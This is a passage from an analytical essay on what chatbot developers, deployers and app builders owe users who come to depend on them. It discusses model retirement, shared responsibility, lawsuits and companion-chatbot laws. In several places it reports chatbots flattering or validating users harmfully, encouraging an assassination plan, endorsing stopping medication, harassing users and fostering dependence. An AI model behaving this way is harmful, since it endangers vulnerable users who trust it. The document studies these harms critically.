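A chatbot's design can make some harm foreseeable. If a chatbot tells people who didn't write yesterday that it missed them, some will predictably feel they ought to write more. A chat window that looks like the one they use with friends makes it even easier to treat the chatbot as a friend. Voinea and colleagues think companies that design products this way can't blame the results on users' mistakes.

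This argument covers people whom Lange's leaves out. Voinea and colleagues mention a man whose AI companion encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth. The Queen had no relationship with the company and had never relied on its product, so the company can't have been her fiduciary, but it could still have a duty not to endanger her. The argument also covers first-time chatbot users and the users of the recipe app.

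However, an ordinary duty to prevent harm requires less when nobody is likely to be hurt. If Firm B planned to change the app's persona and had good reason to think that Mara would cope, that duty might not require the firm to tell her. The duty of candour would, because she relies on the app and may want to decide for herself whether to keep using it.

Even if control creates responsibility, a company can't escape responsibility by giving up control, perhaps by deleting its records or releasing a product it can't alter, because it chose to do so and could have foreseen the risk. Similarly, a toymaker can't excuse a dangerous toy by pointing out that it kept no list of customers and so can't recall it.

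The two approaches can also differ on what a firm should do. Voinea and colleagues recommend limiting memory and personalisation to make users less attached. If Firm B did this after Mara had spent a year confiding in the app, the change might protect her, but it would also take away much of what she had come to rely on. On Lange's account, the firm would need to justify the change to her in a way it wouldn't need to for a new customer.

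### Changing or retiring a model

In 2023 the company behind Replika reduced its chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues, who report that the chatbots had been sexually harassing users, cite the update as an example of a company's power to intervene. But in a case study reported in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), some users described the change as the death of their companion. Lange cites a 2024 study by De Freitas and colleagues in which the share of posts about mental health in the app's online community rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update. The rise doesn't measure how many people became ill, but it suggests that the change was serious for some users.

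Both views of the update can be right. A firm may have to stop its chatbot from harassing people, and it may also owe an explanation and some help to users who will miss the old version. Similarly, a doctor who decides that a sleeping pill is doing more harm than good usually reduces the dose gradually, and stops it at once only if waiting would be more dangerous.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is a better-documented case. Yiwen Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days before GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. At the GPT-5 launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. The company restored the model after an outcry and acknowledged that some people needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's way of talking. It finally retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

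People missed it for different reasons. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the protest hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and complained about losing it without notice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who protest in public may feel more strongly than others, so the figures don't measure how common either reaction was among ChatGPT's users. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts has a similar limitation because it also contains only posts with the hashtag.

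The protests also don't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. If that was a real reason for replacing the model, it was a serious one. But people who rely unhealthily on a model are likely to find its sudden loss especially hard, so the same reason supports withdrawing it more slowly and carefully.

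A provider can also change its service in ways that users can't see. In September 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The firm can do this in good faith if its real reason is a safety requirement and not just its own view of what is good for the user. To be candid, it must still tell the people affected, and a general announcement may never reach someone who is upset and thinks she is talking to the model she picked.

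These duties do not require a firm to keep a model forever. Lange's duty of candour requires a firm to disclose important changes but does not forbid them. An old model costs money to run, and users who never relied on it could fairly object to helping pay for it. Voinea and colleagues add that if a chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, withdrawing it may be the responsible choice, even if it is popular.

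The firm owes users a decent ending. Lange suggests advance notice, an explanation that users can understand, a reasonable transition period and, where possible, a portable copy of their history. The more the firm has encouraged people to rely on the model, the more time it should allow. Two weeks may be plenty for someone who used GPT-4o to plan meals, but it seems short for someone like Mara, who might have consulted it every day for a year. Still, anyone who had followed the dispute in August had reason to expect that the model would be withdrawn. Offering her a newer model might not be enough, since Wu argues that a technical successor doesn't necessarily replace what users valued.

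Even a firm that wants to give proper notice may be unable to. Four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, OpenAI also withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that other companies could build into their own products. An older, fixed version remained available, but it didn't match the later model that ChatGPT's users had known. Similarly, Firm B could promise Mara the adviser she was used to only for as long as Firm A kept the underlying model running.

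## Dividing the duty among developers, deployers and application builders

Suppose Mara tells the app that she feels better and wants to stop taking her antidepressants, and it replies that she knows herself best. She stops that night and becomes very ill. Firm A had found in testing that the model tends to agree with people in long conversations. Firm B had instructed the app to be supportive and never to sound like a doctor. Insurer C had recommended the app to its members as a first place to take health questions.

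Each firm could have made this less likely, but none could have ruled it out alone. Each can also offer a defence that may be true, but Mara is still ill. Firm A can say it warned its customers about the fault and that Firm B wrote the instructions. Firm B can say it cannot retrain the model. Firm C can say it sells insurance and knows nothing about language models.

### The duty to organise

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin deals with such cases through a principle of group responsibility. If someone's interests depend on what several agents do, the group is responsible for organising and carrying out a scheme to protect her. Each member must press for such a scheme as far as it can, then do its assigned part. Firm B therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody had told it to check advice about medicines, because if no firm had that task, all three had failed to make sure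 that one did.

It is unclear, though, how these three firms can owe anything as a group. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that organised groups can be responsible, and Firm B is such a group. But A, B and C have no common board or decision procedure.

Schwenkenbecher (2013) suggests a way round this in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*. In her example, five passers-by find an injured driver in a crashed car. Two keep other cars away, one phones for help, and two pull him out and give first aid. None of them could have saved him alone, and they don't form an organisation. She argues that the five hold the duty jointly, much as two people perform a dance together. If they had all stood and watched, each would have been at fault for not joining in.

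In her view, people can have a joint duty only if they can act together, which requires a common goal and some reason to believe that the others will contribute. She doubts that everyone on earth meets this condition, so she denies that humanity as a whole has a joint duty to end poverty. The three firms meet it easily, because B already has a contract with A and supplies the app that C offers. B is probably the right firm to call the first meeting, since it deals with both of the others.

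Goodin returned to the subject ten years later in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. Murakami explains that Goodin thought a good division of labour should let most people say "It's not my job", as lifeguards let everyone else on a crowded beach stay out of the water. But somebody has to design it, the others have to follow it deliberately, and they all have to keep checking whether it works. If it fails, everyone shares the blame.

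Goodin also distinguishes a duty to do something from a responsibility to see that it happens. Like a father who hires a babysitter, Firm A can let Firm B handle messages about suicide, as long as A has some way of finding out whether B does.

### Rules for dividing the work

Control is the obvious place to start, because a firm can't perform a task it has no power over. In Lange's account, whoever sets the goals of training owes users loyalty in setting them, whoever handles monitoring and revision owes users care and good faith, and firms that share control share these duties.

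However, firms partly choose how much control they have. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, describe how companies that bought from sweatshops resisted responsibility for years, saying that long chains of subcontractors put factory conditions beyond their control. Campaigners answered that the companies should invest in ways of monitoring their suppliers, which lawyers call *due diligence*. A reasonable control rule therefore has to include the control that a firm could gain without great effort or expense. If C doesn't know how the app replies to suicidal members, it can ask to see test results before it signs the contract.

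*Knowledge* is another possible basis for dividing the duty. Firm A knows how its model goes wrong, Firm B can read what Mara writes, and Firm C knows from her claims which tablets she takes. Together they knew enough to protect her. But if the firm that knows about a danger has to deal with it, firms have a reason not to look for dangers. Barry and Macdonald partly remove that reason by holding agents responsible for what they could have learned with reasonable effort. There should also be limits on what the firms tell each other. Mara might be horrified to learn that her insurer had sent her prescriptions to Firm B. But Firm A can explain its model's faults to Firm B without revealing anyone's personal information.

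We could instead look at each firm's *contribution to the dependence*. Suppose Firm A trained a warm model, Firm B added a warm persona, and either alone would have been enough to win Mara's trust. Each firm could then say that she would have relied on the app even without its contribution. Barry and Macdonald have a good answer. If ten people push a rock down a hill onto a car, and any five of them could have moved it, nobody's push was necessary, but all ten can be liable for the damage.

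This rule helps decide which firm owes Mara something extra, such as longer notice or help leaving. It is less useful in an emergency. If B sold the app last month, the new owner did nothing to make Mara depend on it, but only the new owner can change how the app answers her tonight.

A rule based on *benefit* gives the duty to the firms that gain from the app. It seems fair that they should also be responsible for its dangers, but those who gain most may be able to do least about them. Barry and Macdonald point out that poorer shoppers probably benefit most from sweatshops, because they buy the cheapest clothes, while richer shoppers can more easily afford alternatives. Similarly, a small charity that replaced its only counsellor with Mara's app might save a large part of its budget, yet employ nobody who could fix a fault in it.

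Finally, the firms can divide the work by *contract*, so that everyone knows who is supposed to do what. But the stronger firm may dictate the terms, and Firm A could make Firm B accept responsibility for faults that only A can repair. Although a contract can settle which firm pays the other after something goes wrong, it can't reduce what they owe Mara, who never signed it. If it could release A from its duty to her, she would have nobody to turn to if B went bankrupt.

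### The tasks in Mara's case

To illustrate the control and benefit rules, suppose that C signs up its own members and knows their dates of birth. B writes the persona, runs the memory and decides when the app shows an emergency number. For every member who uses the app, B earns £6 a month, A earns £2, and C saves £2 because its members see therapists less often.

The control rule assigns each task to the firm with the most power over the relevant feature, while the benefit rule assigns it to the firm that gains the most from that feature.

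| Feature | Protective task | Firm in control | Firm that gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop the model from agreeing with everything | A | A, which sells the model to many companies |
| Persona | Don't make users feel guilty for leaving | B | B, which keeps more subscribers |
| Memory | Let users delete or take away their history | B | B, whose users find it harder to switch |
| Age checks | Keep children out | C | B, which earns a fee for every user |
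| Crisis response | Get help to a suicidal user | A and B | C, which pays for fewer therapists |
| Withdrawal | Give notice and time to adjust | Whichever firm ends its part | The same firm, which saves the running costs |

The rules conflict on age checks and crisis response. If B had to check ages because it gains most from extra users, it would need to ask everyone for identification, although C already has its members' ages on file. It makes more sense for C to check ages and tell B only that a member is an adult. B could still pay most of the cost. If the checks cost £10,000 a year and the firms divided this in proportion to their gains, B would pay £6,000, and A and C would pay £2,000 each.

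C gains most when the app comforts somebody who would otherwise have seen a therapist, but it can't change the app's replies. Firm A has to train the model to recognise a crisis, and Firm B has to make the app show the right number. C can pay for a nurse to answer the phone. So control seems the better guide to who should do the work, and benefit the better guide to who should pay for it. But paying doesn't release a firm from work that only it can do. B couldn't keep a cruel persona in the app and pay C for more nurses instead.

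A crisis response can also fail when two firms have each done their own part, for example if C changes the nurses' phone number and B's app still shows the old one. Barry and Macdonald discuss legal scholar Gunther Teubner's proposal to give every member of a business network a duty to coordinate with the others, and make them liable for damage that poor coordination causes. French law already imposes such a duty in some parts of health care and social security. Under such a rule, C would have to tell B about the new number, and B would have to check periodically that somebody answers it.

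### Responsibility without blame

After Mara's illness, her family will want to know whose fault it was. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this was often the wrong question. Murakami retells Young's story of Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move out when a company buys her building. Sandy can't afford anything near her job. She finds a one-bedroom flat far away, then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and is close to homelessness. Perhaps nobody she dealt with broke a rule or meant her harm.

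Young calls this *structural injustice*, which large numbers of people produce by acting in ways that most of them consider acceptable. The *liability model*, as she calls it, assigns responsibility to particular agents whose voluntary acts caused a harm, so under it nobody is responsible for Sandy's situation. On Young's *social connection model*, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. The aim is to improve the future, not to punish anyone for the past. Each contributor should decide how much to do by considering its power over the process, how much the process privileges it, its interest in changing the process, and its ability to act with others.

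In Mara's case these considerations single out different parties. Firm A probably has the most power, Firm B makes the most money, and C has an interest in change because it pays when its members fall ill. Young declines to turn her considerations into a formula and leaves each contributor to judge what it can reasonably do, so a firm that would rather do nothing could use that discretion to excuse itself.

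Barry and Macdonald criticise Young for this vagueness and add that such responsibilities are hard to enforce. They also think she pays too little attention to the past. If Firm A ignores a fault for five years while a competitor repairs the same fault at once, A surely owes its users more in the sixth year than the competitor does. Young has trouble explaining why, because on her account a firm's past failures have little effect on its present responsibility.

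Blaming one firm doesn't have to excuse the others. If a factory owner keeps dangerous machines, and a clothing brand makes it harder for her to replace them by demanding faster and cheaper work, both can be responsible for an injury. Barry and Macdonald would extend the liability model to any agent that could reasonably have foreseen its contribution to a harm and avoided it without great sacrifice. All three of Mara's firms seem to meet that standard.

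Sometimes a network of firms has clearly caused a harm, but no one can tell which firm did. For these cases Barry and Macdonald mention another of Teubner's suggestions, *network share liability*, under which each firm pays according to its share in the network. If we measured the shares by what each firm gains from the app, and Mara's illness cost her £100,000, B would pay £60,000 and the others £20,000 each. This should be a last resort, because a careful firm pays at the same rate as a careless one.

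With only three firms and good records, investigators can usually find out what went wrong, so the liability model works well enough. Young's model is more useful for the industry as a whole. Suppose every companion app competes to keep people talking, and Firm B fears that it will lose its users if it alone makes leaving easy. Each company might be following ordinary business practice, but people like Mara would still have only apps that are hard to leave. The companies would have good reason to seek a common standard. The two approaches can support each other. Barry and Macdonald observe that pressure on individual clothing companies gave them some incentive to join schemes such as the Fair Labor Association.

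Young also worried that, under Goodin's scheme, people may conclude that they can carry on as before once the government takes charge of a problem. Murakami replies that they still have public responsibilities, for instance as voters and taxpayers. Similarly, a firm that discovers a danger the regulator has overlooked has to tell someone responsible for dealing with it, even if the firm is right that this isn't its own job.

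### Protections that application builders can't switch off

Some model developers already divide the duty roughly according to who controls what. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lets companies that build on Claude give it a persona and restrict what it talks about, but not turn it against the people who use it. Whatever a company's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when somebody's life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks OpenAI's own top-level rules above the application builder's instructions, which normally come before the user's.

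This arrangement is efficient because one developer can protect the users of thousands of apps, including those whose builders never thought about suicide. It would have helped Mara even if Firm B had told the app to change the subject whenever she mentioned dying. But a developer can only train a model to follow such rules, which doesn't always work, and can't anticipate everything an application builder might do. A persona may obey every rule in each reply and still, over a year, persuade Mara that nobody else understands her.

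Developers pass other duties to deployers and application builders. Anthropic requires companies that build on Claude to accept its usage policies, and treats them as responsible for appropriate use on their own platforms. This makes sense because those companies know their customers better than Anthropic does. But a developer that passes on a duty still has to make sure someone performs it. Firm A can't inspect every recipe app, but it could check the companion apps with the most users and cut off any that ignore its policy.

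The European Union's AI Act (2024) also allows responsibility to pass from one firm to another. For a high-risk system, most duties fall on the firm that puts it on the market under its own name. Another firm takes over those duties if it puts its name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original firm must normally still cooperate and provide the necessary information.

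An app for advice and companionship isn't automatically high-risk under the Act, but a system for pricing health insurance is. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, C would take over these duties if it began using the app to set its members' premiums. That seems right, since C would have created the new danger. If C went on offering the app only for companionship, these rules would not shift any duties to it. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the firms that build on them what the models can and can't do. Firm A would therefore have to explain its model's limitations to B, even though the app isn't high-risk.

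### Models that nobody can take back

All these arrangements assume that Firm A keeps some control over its model. Firm A gives up most of that control if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then download and run the model. It can't correct or withdraw those copies, or see how people use them. Application builders can also retrain their copies, and some may remove the protections that Firm A put in.

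Lange leaves open whether fiduciary duties then fall on the original developer, on whoever runs the copy, or on nobody. If Firm B runs the copy, the duties fall fairly clearly on B under the control rule. B can now retrain the model, so it no longer has its best excuse for the reply about the antidepressants. If B removes a protection, it is responsible for the results.

Firm A still has duties, but it has to fulfil most of them before it publishes the weights. It should test how the model responds to people in danger and describe the faults it finds. It also has to consider what people could do with the model after removing its protections, because it can't withdraw the weights later. The AI Act excuses developers of free and open models from documenting them for other firms, unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. One defence of this exemption is that B can examine an open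 model for itself, but a small firm may not know what to look for, and A can't repair B's copy if B misses a fault.

Suppose, finally, that Mara downloads the model and runs it on her own computer, using a free program with no company in between. This protects her from one of the harms GPT-4o's users complained about, because nobody else can retire the model or change its personality overnight. But nobody monitors it for her either, so if it agrees too readily with what she says about her tablets, it will keep doing so until she notices and replaces it.

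## What courts and legislatures require toward dependent chatbot users

If Mara sued over the advice about her antidepressants, her lawyer would have to show that at least one of the three firms owed her a legal duty. Her dependence on the app wouldn't be enough to establish that duty, because in England, the United States and other common-law countries, people have no general duty to rescue or protect one another, even when helping would be easy.

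Pennsylvania's highest court applied this rule harshly in *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). A landowner had urged a business visitor to jump into a trench of deep water, then let him drown. The court held that the landowner had no duty to pull him out, since the visitor was an adult who had chosen to jump. Goodin would say the landowner plainly had that duty. French and German law is closer to Goodin's view, and makes it a crime not to help someone in danger when it is safe to do so.

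Common-law courts make exceptions for some special relationships. An innkeeper must take reasonable care to protect guests, a railway its passengers, a school its pupils and a jailer prisoners. In each case one side has some control over the other's safety, much as in the vulnerability model. But courts usually start from a list of recognised relationships and extend it by analogy, and the traditional list doesn't include a chatbot company and its users.

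Another exception covers people who start to help. In *Farwell v. Keaton* (1976), a Michigan case, a gang beat up a teenager, Richard Farwell. His friend David Siegrist gave him ice for his head, drove him around for a couple of hours, and then left him unconscious in the car outside Farwell's grandparents' house. Farwell died. The court held that Siegrist had taken on a duty of care, partly because nobody else knew that Farwell needed help. If Firm B told Mara that the app would alert her sister in a crisis, it might take on a duty in a similar way.

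Mara may not need an exception to the no-rescue rule, which protects people who merely fail to help. Firm B sold her a product that gave her bad advice, and companies ordinarily owe customers reasonable care in designing what they sell. The exceptions matter more when the complaint is that a firm knew a user was in danger and did nothing.

### A therapist's duty to protect

The best-known case about that kind of knowledge is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes how Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They asked the campus police to detain him, but the police thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to avoid her. He later killed her. Her parents sued, arguing that somebody should have warned the family or confined Poddar.

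California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person if it is reasonably clear who they are. The doctors' duty to the victim, Tatiana, came from their relationship with their patient, Poddar, and what they had learned through it, even though she didn't depend on them.

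The duty doesn't clearly apply when a patient threatens nobody in particular, and later courts have disagreed about how closely the danger must be tied to a specific victim. It is also limited to danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, although he still owed the patient competent care. According to Lior, 29 American states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit it, and four have no such rule.

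Lior wants courts to consider a similar duty for AI companies. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia after noticing disturbing conversations, but decided not to tell the police because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. In February 2026 she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, in which nine people died, including her.

One argument for extending the duty is that the company may know about a danger nobody else can see. Extending the duty would also let courts ask whether the company acted reasonably once it saw the warning signs, without deciding whether a chatbot is a product or why the model wrote what it did. Lior adds that a company would break fewer confidences than a therapist, since the law protects conversations with software less. This point is weaker, because Mara tells the app things she tells nobody else,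 and weaker legal protection doesn't mean she expects the firm to pass them on.

The main argument against requiring chatbot companies to report dangerous users is that people are bad at predicting violence. Trained therapists find it hard, and a moderator who reads a few messages will probably do worse. The number of users makes this a serious problem. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users a week and one in a million is planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the 800 planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 720 people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly. If the company reported all of them, the police would get more than a thousand false alarms for every real one.

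Lior therefore favours a narrow duty, which would begin with conversations that automated systems flag. But a company might stop monitoring conversations to avoid learning enough to have a duty. She expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, given how much evidence of serious harm already exists.

A duty to suicidal users would avoid one of these difficulties, because the company knows who is in danger. Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. He also alleges that the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If this is true, Google had many chances to act. It is less clear whom it should have told, so Lior suggests even adult users might name an emergency contact.

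### What the lawsuits have and haven't established

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States. Megan Garcia filed it in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia claimed that the company had designed the app defectively, acted negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

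In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and asks only whether it would support a legal claim. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, so early in the case, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The court accepted that a parent could bring such a claim, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so it never decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

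*Raine v. OpenAI* is still undecided. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The strict liability claim doesn't require proof that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the family's argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their allegation that ChatGPT validated Adam's most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says any harm came at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

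In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine's case with 11 others for joint handling, over the family's objection. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all 12 cases until they had a judge to manage them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. These procedural steps don't settle whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

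According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases described in the motion to group them involve deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. All the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. They point to its memory for intimate details, human mannerisms, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. On Goodin's account, OpenAI would owe a user protection because she depended on ChatGPT. In these lawsuits, however, the duty comes from having designed and sold the product, and dependence is mainly part of the harm or of how the product caused it.

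A later suit depends less on long reliance on the chatbot. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says that Mathias used ChatGPT for nearly three years only for things like homework and hiking routes. His conversations became darker in January 2026, and on 30 March he asked it about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents say that OpenAI never warned them. If their account is right, the case for protecting him rests on his age and on what OpenAI could have detected, and it would be just as strong if he had never come to depend on the chatbot.

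Other plaintiffs never used ChatGPT, or sued over what someone else did with it. Families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claim that it helped the gunman. In September 2026, OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A month later it argued that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims, which the plaintiffs had amended by then (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

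Courts can sometimes protect people before deciding who is liable. In April 2026 a woman alleged in a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until 6 May, when he would consider a longer order. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed little burden on the company.

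State governments have also begun to sue. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general brought separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI did too little to protect vulnerable users, including children and the elderly (PYMNTS, *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*). These cases could help people who depend on a chatbot but lack the money or energy to go to court themselves.

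### Statutes for companion chatbots

Legislatures can create duties without waiting for a court to recognise a new special relationship. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the laws of New York and California, an Australian industry code and OpenAI's own policies, and sorts their requirements into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep children out or stop a chatbot from producing harmful content. Relational measures deal with unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots, and accountability measures let outsiders check what the company does.

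The table also includes China's rules on human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, and the European Union's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The entry for China is based on the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Offering an AI companion | The company that provides it | Remind users at the start and every three hours that it isn't human; refer suicidal users to crisis services |
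| California's SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot, more broadly defined | The company that provides it | Disclose that it isn't human if people could be misled, and always to children; have a crisis protocol and report on it; keep sexual material from minors |
| Australia's code | A risk of producing restricted content, such as material about self-harm | AI services and platforms that distribute models | Assess the risk; check ages or add safeguards; handle complaints; report every year |
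| China's draft | Offering human-like emotional interaction | The service provider | Watch for dependence and intervene; have a person take over in a suicidal crisis; make leaving easy |
| EU ban | Exploiting certain vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | Don't do it |

New York's law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research, so Fraser and colleagues are unsure whether it covers ChatGPT. California's exempts only systems used solely for such purposes, so ChatGPT clearly isn't exempt. California's wider definition seems better, since many of the people in the lawsuits were using a general-purpose chatbot. Both laws would probably apply to Mara's app, which openly offers companionship.

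The New York and California laws would do little for a dependent user before a crisis. Suppose she spends twice as long on the app as she did three months ago and has stopped answering her friends. New York would require the app to remind her every three hours that it isn't human, which she already knows. California would require the app to tell her this only if a reasonable person might be misled. The firm would have to refer her to a crisis service only if she expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. If it broke California's law and she was harmed as a result, she could sue for damages, but Fraser and colleagues point out that lawsuits take time and money and cause distress, which someone in her condition may not be able to manage.

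China's draft comes closest to making a user's dependence trigger a provider's duties. It would require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to step in when they find signs of addiction. They could not design a service to replace people's social lives, and would have to give a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Firm B would have to notice the change in Mara, but it could only do so by watching her closely, and under Chinese law the government may have considerable power over the firm that holds the results.

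Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation" and distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act mentions extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations. A regulator might count being alone in a new city as another, but Mara's dependence on the app isn't obviously one, especially if the app itself produced it. A separate ban on manipulative techniques might fit better if the app made her feel guilty for leaving. Neither ban requires a firm to help a user whose trouble it didn't cause.

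According to Fraser and colleagues, OpenAI's own policies address users' relationships with chatbots more fully than the American laws or the Australian code. The policies provide for responding to signs that a user has become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT and for alerting parents when a child is in acute distress. But OpenAI wrote these policies and can change them, and outsiders can't easily tell how well it follows them. The Australian code is stronger in this respect because companies that break it face fines of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars.

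### The case for a general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want lawmakers to combine the best of these rules and go further. They argue that a list of specific dangers leaves out the main one, the power companies gain over people who rely on their chatbots for companionship. The companies profit from this reliance, while users and their families bear most of the harm. Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty on chatbot providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests, because many areas of law already impose duties on powerful parties who benefit from others' reliance.

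A duty to take reasonable care is different from a duty to act in the user's best interests. A company that makes ladders must take reasonable care that they don't collapse, but it needn't ask whether buying another ladder is in the customer's best interests. The duty of reasonable care is easier to defend, because courts have long required it of manufacturers. The best-interests duty is closer to the fiduciary duty that Lange bases on a firm's undertaking, and it seems too demanding for a recipe app whose users start talking to it about their divorces.

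Companies will complain that they can't know in advance what an open-ended duty requires. Fraser and colleagues expect this complaint, and describe how the United Kingdom set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, which protect any company that follows them. Under their proposal, regulators and companies could develop guidance together, but following it wouldn't prove that a company had been careful enough.

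Drivers already have a vague duty to take reasonable care, but a century of court decisions has roughly established what it means. Chatbot companies have almost no such decisions to rely on. Until they have more, it would be fair to treat following good guidance as strong evidence of care, but still hold a company liable if it knew about a danger the guidance overlooked.

The duty could also encourage companies to monitor their users too closely. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI figures from 2025 suggesting that more than a million conversations a week involve suicidal thoughts. A company that feared a lawsuit over each conversation might read far more private messages than it needed to, or call the police on people who only wanted to talk. A standard of reasonable care should count these mistakes against the company too. A legislature could write this into the duty by holding companies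 responsible for harmful false alarms as well as missed crises.

In the United States, companies will argue that holding them liable for a chatbot's words violates freedom of speech. The litigation over social media addiction suggests one answer. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a California case in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, distinguishing liability for content from liability for design features that cause harm regardless of the content. Meta expects a higher court to reverse it.

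That distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot. Endless scrolling is a design feature whatever the posts contain, but a chatbot's warmth consists largely of what it writes. If the app tells Mara that it will be lonely without her, that sentence is both content and a result of design. Courts could more safely begin with design choices that don't depend on particular sentences, such as training a model to maximise the time people spend with it or giving users no way to reach help.

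Finally, a company might respond to the duty by withdrawing a useful service from the people most likely to sue. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after several families sued it. Fraser and colleagues worry less about such restrictions than they would for social media, because young people can still use safer chatbots. They want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with enough notice, which companies have often failed to do.

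The duty of care can discourage abrupt withdrawal if it covers how a company ends a service as well as how it runs one. The common law usually lets people stop helping someone once they have started, as long as they don't leave that person worse off or in immediate danger. A company could close its companion service on those terms, but if it locked out a suicidal user at midnight with only an error message, it would be acting much as Siegrist did when he left his friend in the car.

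## When protection deepens dependence

Suppose Mara needed half an hour to write a difficult message to her manager before she had the app, and the app now does it in a minute. After a year without practice, she would need an hour to write one herself and would trust the result less. The app saved her 29 minutes a message at first and now saves her 59, so she has more reason to use it than when she started.

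Help creates a loop like this when it replaces a person's own efforts and an ability she would have practiced fades or never develops. She then needs more help and gets even less practice. Plenty of help doesn't have this effect. Reading glasses don't, because going without them wouldn't have improved the wearer's eyesight.

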